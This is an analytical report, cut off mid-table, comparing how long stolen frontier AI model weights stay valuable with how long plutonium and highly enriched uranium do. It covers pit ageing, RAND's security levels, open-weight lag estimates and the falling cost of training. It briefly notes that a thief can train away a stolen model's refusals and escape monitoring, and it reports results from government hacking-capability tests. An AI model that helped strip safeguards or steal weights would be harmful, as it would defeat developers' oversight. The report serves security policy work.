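# How Fast Stolen AI Model Weights Lose Their Value, Compared with Plutonium

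## The two things compared, and three ways to lose value

Governments and companies want to protect both nuclear bomb materials and the weights of leading artificial intelligence (AI) models from theft, but the two stay worth stealing for different lengths of time. A state that holds plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the materials that make a nuclear bomb possible, can still put them in weapons decades after producing them. The weights of a leading AI model are a computer file that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, yet within months of the model's release anyone may be able to download a different model that performs as well.

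### Fissile material

Fissile material can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear bomb. A neutron splits the nucleus of an atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split other nuclei. The two fissile materials that matter most for weapons are highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium. Every type of nuclear explosive needs fissile material, from the first fission bombs to modern thermonuclear ones (Friess, Kütt and colleagues, *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*).

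Highly enriched uranium and plutonium both have to be manufactured. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the variant (isotope) that a bomb needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically and physically so similar that separating the two is slow and expensive. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20% uranium-235, and weapon designers prefer 90% or more. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so a state that wants it has to irradiate uranium in a reactor and then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel. The fuel is so radioactive that the extraction plant needs heavy shielding and remote handling, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009).

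Designing a crude bomb is easier than getting the material for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), an American foreign-policy institute, judged that most states could design an early-generation weapon, and noted that some American college students had produced plausible designs from unclassified information. Building a weapon that a military would rely on takes a proper technical team, but the institute still called getting the material "the major technical barrier". The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, also spent far more on material than on design. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists costs totalling $1.89 billion in the money of the time. About 84% of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites for enriching uranium and making plutonium, and about 4% to Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs.

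So a thief who gets enough fissile material skips most of the work of making a nuclear weapon. IPFM, an international panel of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025.

### Model weights

The AI models in this report are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model's behavior depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by having it process an enormous amount of text and other data while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. Anyone with a file of the finished weights and suitable software and chips can run the model.

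A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached at a given date, so a model can drop out of the frontier without changing. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall weights once they are published.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, is the standard work on guarding unpublished weights. It focuses on weights because so many costly inputs go into that one file: chips, data, and the developer's improvements to the training process. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. It estimates that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly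 750 words). To run a stolen model, a thief needs chips and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit.

An open-weight model shows roughly what it takes to run a large model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, has about 1.6 trillion weights. Spheron, a firm that rents out AI chips, estimates that the model needs 871 gigabytes of chip memory when compressed to four bits per weight. Spheron's lowest price for that much memory is $26.56 an hour. At sixteen bits per weight, the model needs about 3,485 gigabytes, more than one of the firm's eight-chip machines can hold. Customers of the cloud company Vultr can start the model on eight Nvidia chips with a single command, using free public software. These are vendors' figures, and Spheron's assume one short request at a time, so a thief with thousands of users would pay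 much more, though still very little compared with the cost of training.

A thief with a closed model would have no such instructions. RAND's team thought the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Nevo was a little more cautious in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He said that the weights do not always reveal the whole architecture and that the thief also needs some understanding of machine learning, but he considered both minor obstacles compared with producing the weights. He also pointed out that the developer's safeguards mostly stop working once the thief has the model, because nobody monitors what the thief asks and further training can remove the refusals the developer trained in. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time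 had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how for building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them algorithmic insights. A thief can use stolen weights immediately but gets only one model, whereas a stolen method can improve many later models if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

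### Why nuclear security comes into it

Model weights are compared with plutonium because in each case most of the cost and difficulty goes into one object, and whoever steals it avoids that cost. States are among the likely thieves in both cases. A theft may also harm people who have no connection with the owner, which is why RAND treats the security of weights as a matter of national security as well as commerce. RAND's strictest benchmark is protection equivalent to that given to the most sensitive American government secrets, and RAND doubted that companies could reach it without help from the national security community.

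Weights differ from plutonium in ways that make them harder to guard. Stealing plutonium leaves less of it behind, so careful stocktaking can expose the theft, but copying a file leaves the original where it was. The thief can also run the copied file any number of times and pass on further copies without giving anything up, whereas a bomb uses up its material.

The comparison is weaker on lifetime. Plutonium stays usable for so long that there is no obvious date to stop guarding it. Whether model weights that need the same protection also need it for as long depends on why things stop being worth stealing.

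### Decay, obsolescence and loss of exclusivity

Sometimes a thing loses value through physical decay, which means the thing itself changes. Milk, for example, goes sour regardless of what other people do.

One way a thing loses value is obsolescence, in which it stays the same but something better appears. A DVD player still plays discs as well as it did when new, but few people would pay the old price for it now that they can stream films.

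Something can also lose value through loss of exclusivity, when other people get the same thing even though nothing better has appeared. A newspaper with an exclusive story in the morning can charge for being the only source. By evening, every rival has run the story and the paper can no longer do that, though the story is still as true and interesting as it was.

The first of these affects fissile material, at a rate fixed by physics that is very slow for weapons purposes, but it does not affect model weights. A file is a sequence of numbers, and a routine check can establish whether a copy matches the original exactly. Disks fail, but a file can be copied to a new disk before that happens. Somebody who stole a set of weights in 2026 and kept the software and chips to run them would have a model in 2046 that was as good at chemistry and programming as on the day of the theft.

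A model goes stale because the world changes while the file stays the same. Its training data stop at some date, so it has no information about later events, but the holder can make up much of the difference by giving it recent documents. Similarly, if a model that is good at breaking into computer systems becomes less useful for that, it is because people have repaired the flaws it could exploit.

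Weights lose value only through what other people do: rivals train better models, developers publish equally good ones, and defenders fix weaknesses. A physicist can predict how a lump of plutonium will change by examining it, but nobody can tell from a file of weights how long it will stay valuable, because that depends on the rest of the industry. The weights would stay valuable for longer if the industry slowed down.

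Obsolescence and loss of exclusivity also affect a stolen model's value differently. When a company releases a better closed model, the stolen one loses relative value, which is what a model is worth because it is better than what others have. It keeps all its absolute value, which is what the holder can use it to do, whatever others have. If it could help someone plan a cyberattack last week, it still can this week. The new closed model also doesn't replace it for every purpose, because users of the new one are subject to the company's monitoring and refusals.

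Once an equally good open-weight model is released, the stolen file keeps its absolute value, but the theft no longer gives the thief anything that a free download would not. This ends the file's useful life, the period when stolen weights give the thief something they could not get without the theft. The open-weight lag is the time between a frontier model's release and the release of an equally good open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lead of the best closed models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at "only several months". These are gaps on particular tests, and a model can match another on a test without matching it in everything a thief might care about.

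The danger may remain after a stolen model's useful life ends. If the stolen model was dangerous, an open-weight model that equals it is presumably dangerous too, and now everyone has it. But there is no longer any point in guarding that one file. RAND similarly says that once a developer makes a model public, securing particular copies of it has no value.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale is the one most used here to define "strong protection". To develop it, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, sorted attackers into five categories by the resources behind a single operation, and defined a security level to match each.

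| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
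| 4 | Leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access and infrastructure that took decades to build |

The levels are cumulative, and RAND's wording is more cautious at the higher ones. A level 1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while level 5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and warned that some of the measures might take years to put in place. The experts agreed reasonably well about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed almost completely about the top of the scale. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority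 state operation.

The table includes the attacker's time, and RAND's levels measure how strong protection is, but neither shows how long a particular model needs protection. That matters because the upper levels make a company's work considerably slower and less convenient, and some preparations take years, while a lead may last only months.

Rodriguez asked Nevo in their interview whether stolen weights have limited value because newer models will soon surpass them. Nevo thought it depended on what the thief wanted. Being surpassed matters when countries are competing to have the best models, though even then a theft might put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But if the thief wanted to do something terrible with the model, Nevo did not think it mattered that the company had a more capable one a few months later.

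That answer leaves three questions open. How long does a given set of weights need strong protection? How much does a thief gain from weights that others may match within months? If the gain is too small, do the methods for building models become a better target?

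## Why plutonium and highly enriched uranium keep their weapons value

Plutonium and uranium are both radioactive, so they do change with age, but physicists can predict how fast. Every radioactive isotope has a half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay into something else. If T is the half-life and t is the time that has passed, then

share left = 2^(−t/T)

Half the atoms of a radioactive material remain after one half-life, and a quarter remain after two. Most of the plutonium in a weapon is plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,110 years according to *U.S. Weapons Plutonium Aging Gracefully* (2007), an article from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. After 50 years, the share left is 2^(−50/24,110), or 99.86%. A state that stored a kilogram of plutonium-239 in 1976 would have lost about 1.4 grams of it to decay by 2026.

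| Isotope | Where it occurs | Half-life | Left after 10 years | Left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | HEU | about 700 million years | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |
| Plutonium-239 | Main part of weapons plutonium | about 24,100 years | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| Plutonium-241 | Minor part of weapons plutonium | about 14 years | 62% | 9% |
| Tritium | Gas in modern warheads | 12.3 years | 57% | 6% |

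Uranium-235 decays the slowest of the four, losing only about one atom in 20 million over 50 years. The last two rows seem much less consistent with the idea that bomb ingredients stay usable for decades.

### Plutonium-241 and americium

Plutonium-241 matters less than its half-life suggests. It makes up only about 0.5% of the alloy in American weapon cores, according to *Pit Lifetime*, a review for the US government by Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007). Fifty years of decay therefore removes a little under 0.5% of the alloy.

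Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, which is less likely to split when a neutron hits it, so the material becomes slightly worse at sustaining a chain reaction. Americium-241 also gives off heat and penetrating radiation, which makes old plutonium more unpleasant to work with. Its half-life is over 400 years, so it remains in the material for centuries. Both effects are larger in plutonium from ordinary power reactors, which contains much more plutonium-241.

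But chemists can remove the americium, which is much easier than enriching uranium because americium and plutonium are different elements. One method is to stir molten plutonium with a molten salt that reacts with the americium first and draws it out of the metal. An owner who does this after 50 years won't need to do it again for a long time, since only 9% of the original plutonium-241 remains to make new americium.

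Hemley and colleagues calculated that weapon cores would last from several hundred to over a thousand years if these changes in composition were the only kind of ageing.

### How long a weapon core lasts

Decay also damages the surrounding metal, which worried weapon scientists more. About 29 of every million plutonium-239 atoms decay each year. Each one shoots out a helium nucleus and becomes a uranium atom, which recoils and knocks thousands of its neighbours out of position. About 90% of the displaced atoms return to a normal position within 200 billionths of a second. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that the average plutonium atom is knocked out of place once every ten years, so after 50 years a typical atom has been displaced about five times, even though 99.9% of the atoms are still plutonium.

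The damage could in theory ruin a weapon. Helium collects in tiny bubbles, and bubbles and gaps make some irradiated metals, such as reactor steels, swell suddenly. A weapon's plutonium core, or pit, has to keep its shape because conventional explosives must squeeze it very precisely to start the chain reaction. The United States stopped underground tests in 1992, so it could no longer check old weapons by exploding them, and its main pit factory had closed in 1989.

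In 1997 the US government began a $100 million study at its two nuclear weapons design laboratories, Livermore and Los Alamos. The researchers reviewed records of underground tests that had used pits of various ages, measured samples of old plutonium, and simulated how an ageing pit would perform. The oldest American weapons plutonium available was only about 45 years old, so they also made some that aged faster. They mixed in 7.5% plutonium-238, which has a half-life of 87 years, and the mixture accumulated radiation damage 16 times as fast as normal weapons plutonium. After five years it had as much damage as 80-year-old metal.

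The laboratories concluded in 2006 that most plutonium pits would last at least 85 years, 25 to 40 years longer than earlier estimates. JASON, an independent panel of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the work. In that review, Hemley and colleagues estimated a minimum lifetime of more than 100 years for most pit types and said there were clear remedies for the weapons with shorter estimates.

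These figures are a bit different from an ordinary use-by date. For each type of weapon, the designers estimate a margin M, which is how far the first stage's expected energy release exceeds what it needs to set off the second stage. They also estimate the uncertainty U in that figure. The government certifies the weapon each year only if M is greater than U, so a pit's lifetime ends when ageing has brought M down to U. If ageing reduces the margin by a well-known amount S each year, the lifetime T is

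T = (M₀ − U₀) / S

where M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new pit. To take invented numbers, a margin of 30, an uncertainty of 10 and a loss of 0.1 a year give a lifetime of 200 years. With an uncertainty of 25, the same pit, ageing at the same rate, gets 50 years. A short official lifetime can therefore mean that scientists know too little about the weapon, even if the plutonium is in good condition.

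Later measurements mostly supported the 2006 result. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Plutonium at 150 Years* (2012) describes fast-ageing samples that had reached the equivalent of 150 years. They had become stronger and more brittle, but the researchers found no sudden swelling and expected the metal to expand by only about 0.25% in a century. The doped samples may not behave like naturally aged plutonium. A scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory has described difficulties in drawing conclusions from such mixtures, and his group built instruments sensitive enough to measure ageing in ordinary plutonium over a few hours.

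### The dispute over new pits

JASON sounded more worried in a short 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, forwarded to Congress. It saw no impending problem, but thought the laboratories had given ageing research too little priority and that their computer models might not be valid for very old pits. It urged the government to restart pit production as quickly as possible because, even if all went well, some pits would be 80 years old by the time the government had rebuilt the factories and expertise.

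Critics thought this advice went beyond the published evidence. Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained in the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020) that the letter contained no data. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) estimated that current American pits will last at least 60 more years and proposed pausing one of the two planned factories.

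The latest review, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), found that the plutonium in American weapons "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes do not call present performance into question. But scientists have observed some effects of ageing since 2010, and the public summary gives no new lifetime estimate in years. JASON expects updated estimates for each weapon by the 2030 financial year.

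Both supporters and opponents of the new pit factories can cite this study. In *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study*, Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns against the factories, notes that the average pit is about 43 years old and takes the study to mean that little if anything has changed since 2006. That seems slightly too strong, given the effects seen since 2010. JASON still wants the country to be able to make new pits in case ageing causes trouble later. Outsiders can't check much of this because NNSA has withheld the full report, as Liang (2026) pointed out in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*.

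The disagreement is about whether sophisticated warheads will perform almost exactly as designed after a century without a test. A lot of money is at stake, including a provisional $25 billion for one factory, but nobody in the debate claims that century-old plutonium would be useless to someone who wanted a bomb.

### A worn-out part is still usable metal

If a pit did age too much, its owner would still have the plutonium. According to Livermore's 2012 article, workers at the old American factory made pits by melting plutonium, pouring it into a mould, then rolling and pressing it into shape. Melting an old pit repairs the damage to the crystal structure and releases the trapped helium. Chemical purification removes the americium, and the metal is then nearly as good as new.

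Recasting plutonium is difficult because the metal is toxic and hard to machine, and it changes volume as it cools. Even the United States made only 31 pits between 2007 and 2011, by Liang's count. But a thief would probably have to reshape the plutonium anyway to fit their own design. They would also have no yearly certification to pass, so a small loss of performance would hardly matter.

HEU is easier to keep than plutonium. Uranium-235 decays nearly 30,000 times more slowly than plutonium-239, so very little radiation damage builds up over any period a thief or government would care about. The metal corrodes in damp air, but the owner can clean and recast it.

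### Tritium does expire

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen. In a modern warhead, a small amount of gas containing tritium is held ready to enter the pit as it explodes. The heat makes the gas undergo fusion, which releases a burst of neutrons that split more of the plutonium. This process, called boosting, lets designers get a large explosion from a small, light weapon.

Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so about 5.5% of it decays each year. Countries with boosted warheads have to replace the gas regularly and keep making more. The United States makes it by putting rods containing lithium in a civilian power reactor in Tennessee. If a government lost its tritium supply, its boosted warheads would become unreliable within years, even though the plutonium in them would still be usable.

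Fissile material keeps its weapons value for decades because it can be used in a simple fission bomb, which needs no tritium. The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki had none. A finished modern warhead contains tritium that decays and must be replaced, so someone who stole one and could not maintain it would have less time to use it as designed.

### Better bombs don't make simple ones harmless

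Plutonium and highly enriched uranium decay slowly, and newer weapons haven't made old material obsolete. The Hiroshima bomb released energy equivalent to about 15,000 tonnes of conventional explosive, and within a decade the United States had tested a weapon about a thousand times as powerful. Yet a copy of the Hiroshima bomb would do as much damage to a city today as it did in 1945, whatever weapons other countries have.

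Some bomb designs have become obsolete. The Hiroshima design was heavy and used a great deal of uranium for the energy it released, so the United States soon stopped making it. But the material can be used in other designs, so an owner can put the uranium from an old bomb into a better one. A state that wants to destroy missiles in hardened silos or get past missile defences cares a lot about how its weapons compare with its rival's, but a crude bomb is enough for a group that wants to threaten a city.

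Plutonium and HEU haven't lost much value from being held by more than one country, either. The world has enough fissile material for many thousands of bombs, but almost all of it is guarded. Somebody with none gains nothing from Russia's hundreds of tonnes. HEU would lose much of its value if anyone could get it for free, as they can with an open-weight model.

### South Africa, the smuggled samples and Iran

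South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990, but it kept the highly enriched uranium. In November 2007, armed intruders got through the electrified fence at Pelindaba, the site near Pretoria where the country stored the uranium, reached an emergency control room and shot a member of staff. They left without any uranium and their aim remains unclear, so the break-in is weak evidence that anyone was after bomb material. But the uranium would have been as useful to a bomb-maker as ever, more than 15 years after South Africa dismantled the weapons.

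Smugglers have also tried to sell HEU. Police and customs officers seized small samples in Bulgaria in 1999, France in 2001 and Moldova in 2011. Each weighed a few grams at most, while a simple uranium bomb needs tens of kilograms. Investigators reportedly saw enough similarities to suspect a common origin. If they were right, either the material left the same place more than once, or somebody kept stolen uranium for a decade or more while looking for buyers. A seller could wait that long because HEU does not lose quality in storage.

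Iran's stock of enriched uranium currently causes the most concern. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that the country had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept*. Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes far less work than reaching 60%.

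Inspectors haven't been able to verify the stock since the attacks. Grossi said in June 2026 that most people believed it was still near Isfahan (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant there, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. The agency still doesn't know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). There is no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to move towards a bomb.

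In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany warned that inspectors had lost track of Iran's HEU for about 18 months, Israel National News reported in *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The inspectors' information became badly out of date in that time, while the uranium stayed the same. Any that survived the bombing and stayed sealed from the air is still enriched to 60%, and will be in 2050 unless somebody dilutes it, enriches it further or puts it in a reactor.

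### What does end the value

Workers can dilute HEU with uranium that contains very little uranium-235 until the blend is too weak for a bomb. Diluting Iran's 440.9 kilograms from 60% to 5%, the top of the usual range for power-station fuel, would take about 5.2 tonnes of depleted uranium containing 0.3% uranium-235. Russia disposed of 500 tonnes of weapons HEU this way between 1993 and 2013, and American power stations used the diluted uranium as fuel.

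US officials said in June 2026 that Iran had agreed to dilute its stock of enriched uranium. But according to Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026), the interim text committed Iran to discussing a mechanism for doing so, with dilution on site under IAEA supervision as the minimum. Inspectors still had no access in November, and at the end of that month Iran's foreign minister said there was nothing new in the talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi*.

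A country with a working enrichment plant could also reverse dilution by enriching the blend again, starting from an enrichment level well above that of natural uranium. Dilution protects much better against a thief, who is unlikely to have such a plant.

Dilution is less reliable for plutonium, because a chemist can separate it from another element and almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes can work in a bomb. The main ways to dispose of it are to use it as reactor fuel or bury it deep underground. A reactor splits some of the plutonium and leaves the rest in spent fuel, where the radiation deters thieves. But much of that radiation comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, so only about a tenth of the caesium remains after a century. By then the fuel is easier to steal, and its plutonium has hardly decayed.

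The IAEA's rules also depend on the condition of the material, and they set no age at which a country can stop accounting for its plutonium. Under the agency's standard agreement with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, safeguards (the reporting and inspections that check nobody has diverted material) can end when the agency determines that the material has been used up, is too diluted to use in any relevant nuclear activity, or is practically impossible to recover. HEU blended down to reactor fuel doesn't meet that test, so inspectors keep counting it. Spent fuel also stays under safeguards, even in a deep repository.

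## How quickly a frontier model is overtaken

How long a frontier model stays ahead depends on what counts as overtaking it. A better closed model usually appears within about two months, and an equally good open-weight model within roughly four to eight months. Published estimates imply that the cost of training an equal model halves every two to eight months. These developments don't reduce the value of a stolen model equally, because a thief can't download a rival's closed model and may lack the skill to train even a cheap one.

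### Time in the lead

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year from March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Claude 3 Opus, from the American company Anthropic, replaced GPT-4 as the leading model in March 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times by the end of June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

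Some of those changes hardly mattered. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 23 days later. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.45 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.72, but the uncertainty range for each runs from about 151 to 161, so the scores don't show which model was better.

The time a frontier model spends in the lead shows how long a stolen copy keeps its full value relative to other models. That value matters mainly to a thief who needs the best model in the world, perhaps because a rival state has the second best. Time in the lead is a poor guide to how long the model stays useful.

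### Open-weight lag

For most thieves, the more relevant date is when an equal model becomes free to download. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

For each day in the period, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. They counted the time since that date as that day's lag, then averaged the lags over all the days.

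The length of the lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. ECI scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that was probably worse could still count. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months. Six months is probably the safer figure for someone deciding when to stop guarding the weights, since a thief may still want a model that is probably better than the free one.

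A simpler method gives shorter lags. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before the release of a model's weights a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. It uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on 1 September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at release.

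By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and nobody had yet published a better open-weight model. Epoch's average includes the days spent waiting for one, whereas a lag measured at release does not.

Measuring at release also hides how much the wait varies between closed models. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, only 71 days behind the frontier. Yet *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that it took more than a year for this model to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both can be true because closed models improved slowly after GPT-4, so by the time Meta caught up with GPT-4, it had nearly caught up with the newer closed models too. Stealing GPT-4 at release would have given a thief an exclusive model for over a year, compared with perhaps ten weeks for the best model of May 2024.

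### Why one model can be two months behind or eight

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, estimates a longer lag than Epoch or Raschka. In May 2026, CAISI judged that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model released in April, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI borrowed its method from exam marking. It treats models as students and test tasks as questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then

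p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, with equal weight for each of five fields. On its published scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The gap means that the odds of GPT-5.5 solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

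The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on simulated attacks that take many steps. DeepSeek had already published its own comparison, so there are at least four estimates of how far this model is behind the frontier.

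| Who tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro | On what | Closest closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as analysed by CAISI | Tests that DeepSeek chose to report | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | A simulated attack on a company network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine tests in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

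The choice of tests explains much of the spread. On a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44% and 60%. Developers can train a model towards public tests, and some public questions end up in training data by accident. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and thinks its estimate may be too short for that reason.

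Artificial Analysis showed the size of this effect in October 2026, when it rebuilt its main index so that private tests or hidden answers made up 60% of the weight and long practical tasks counted for more. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The models hadn't got worse, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led one of the nine tests. But anyone who had used the old index to decide that a closed model no longer needed guarding would have decided too early.

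Some published figures measure the gap between countries rather than the open-weight lag. Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. People easily confuse the two measures because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

### Lags in particular skills

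A thief cares how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at the task the thief wants done. Hacking is the dangerous ability with the best public measurements. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model in June 2026 and performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated network attack, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing.

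But in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match these two.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier in general ability when Moonshot published its weights, by Raschka's measure. In July the British and American AI institutes jointly tested its hacking ability and found it well below that of the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated company network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

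Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which only closed models had done before. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route to the end, so a real company would be a harder target.

Later in the year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a version of Epoch's index built only from hacking tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than the general average, as is the lag of about seven months that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

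### Whether the lag is growing

The published figures don't show a clear trend. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones in September. Mozilla based this on the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. By its calculation, this lag means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones. Mozilla openly favours open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

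In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models might soon be nine months behind. The US government had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American developers had made it harder to train new models on their models' outputs, a method called distillation. The nine-month lag was only a forecast, though, and a few weeks earlier Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro with a lag of about two months.

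A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to eight months in general ability at the end of 2026. The lower end comes from generous comparisons on mostly public tests, and the upper end from a stricter test of one model. The range for hacking is about the same, but the measured lags cluster nearer the top. Nobody yet knows how long open-weight models will take to match the jumps of April 2026.

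### The falling cost of making an equal model

A stolen model would lose some of its value even if nobody published anything, because better training methods let rivals reach the same ability with less computing. Suppose a capability costs C₀ to produce today and that the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t months it costs

C(t) = C₀ × r^(−t/12)

Setting this to half of C₀ and solving for t gives the half-life of the cost in months:

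h = 12 ln 2 / ln r

The curve has the same shape as plutonium's decay, but h is under eight months for all the estimates below.

Researchers disagree a great deal about r. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% range: five to 14 months), which makes r roughly 3. Performance here meant how well a model predicts the next word in a text, so the estimate leaves out most of what developers do to a model after the first stage of training.

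*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on many tests instead and got an r of about 6. The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). For each level of ability, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with record-low amounts of computing. The median r across these lines is 16, and an average weighted by his judgement of which levels were most informative is 60. Scher described this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

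| r | Source | Half-life of the cost | A $100 million capability one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 7.6 months | $33 million |
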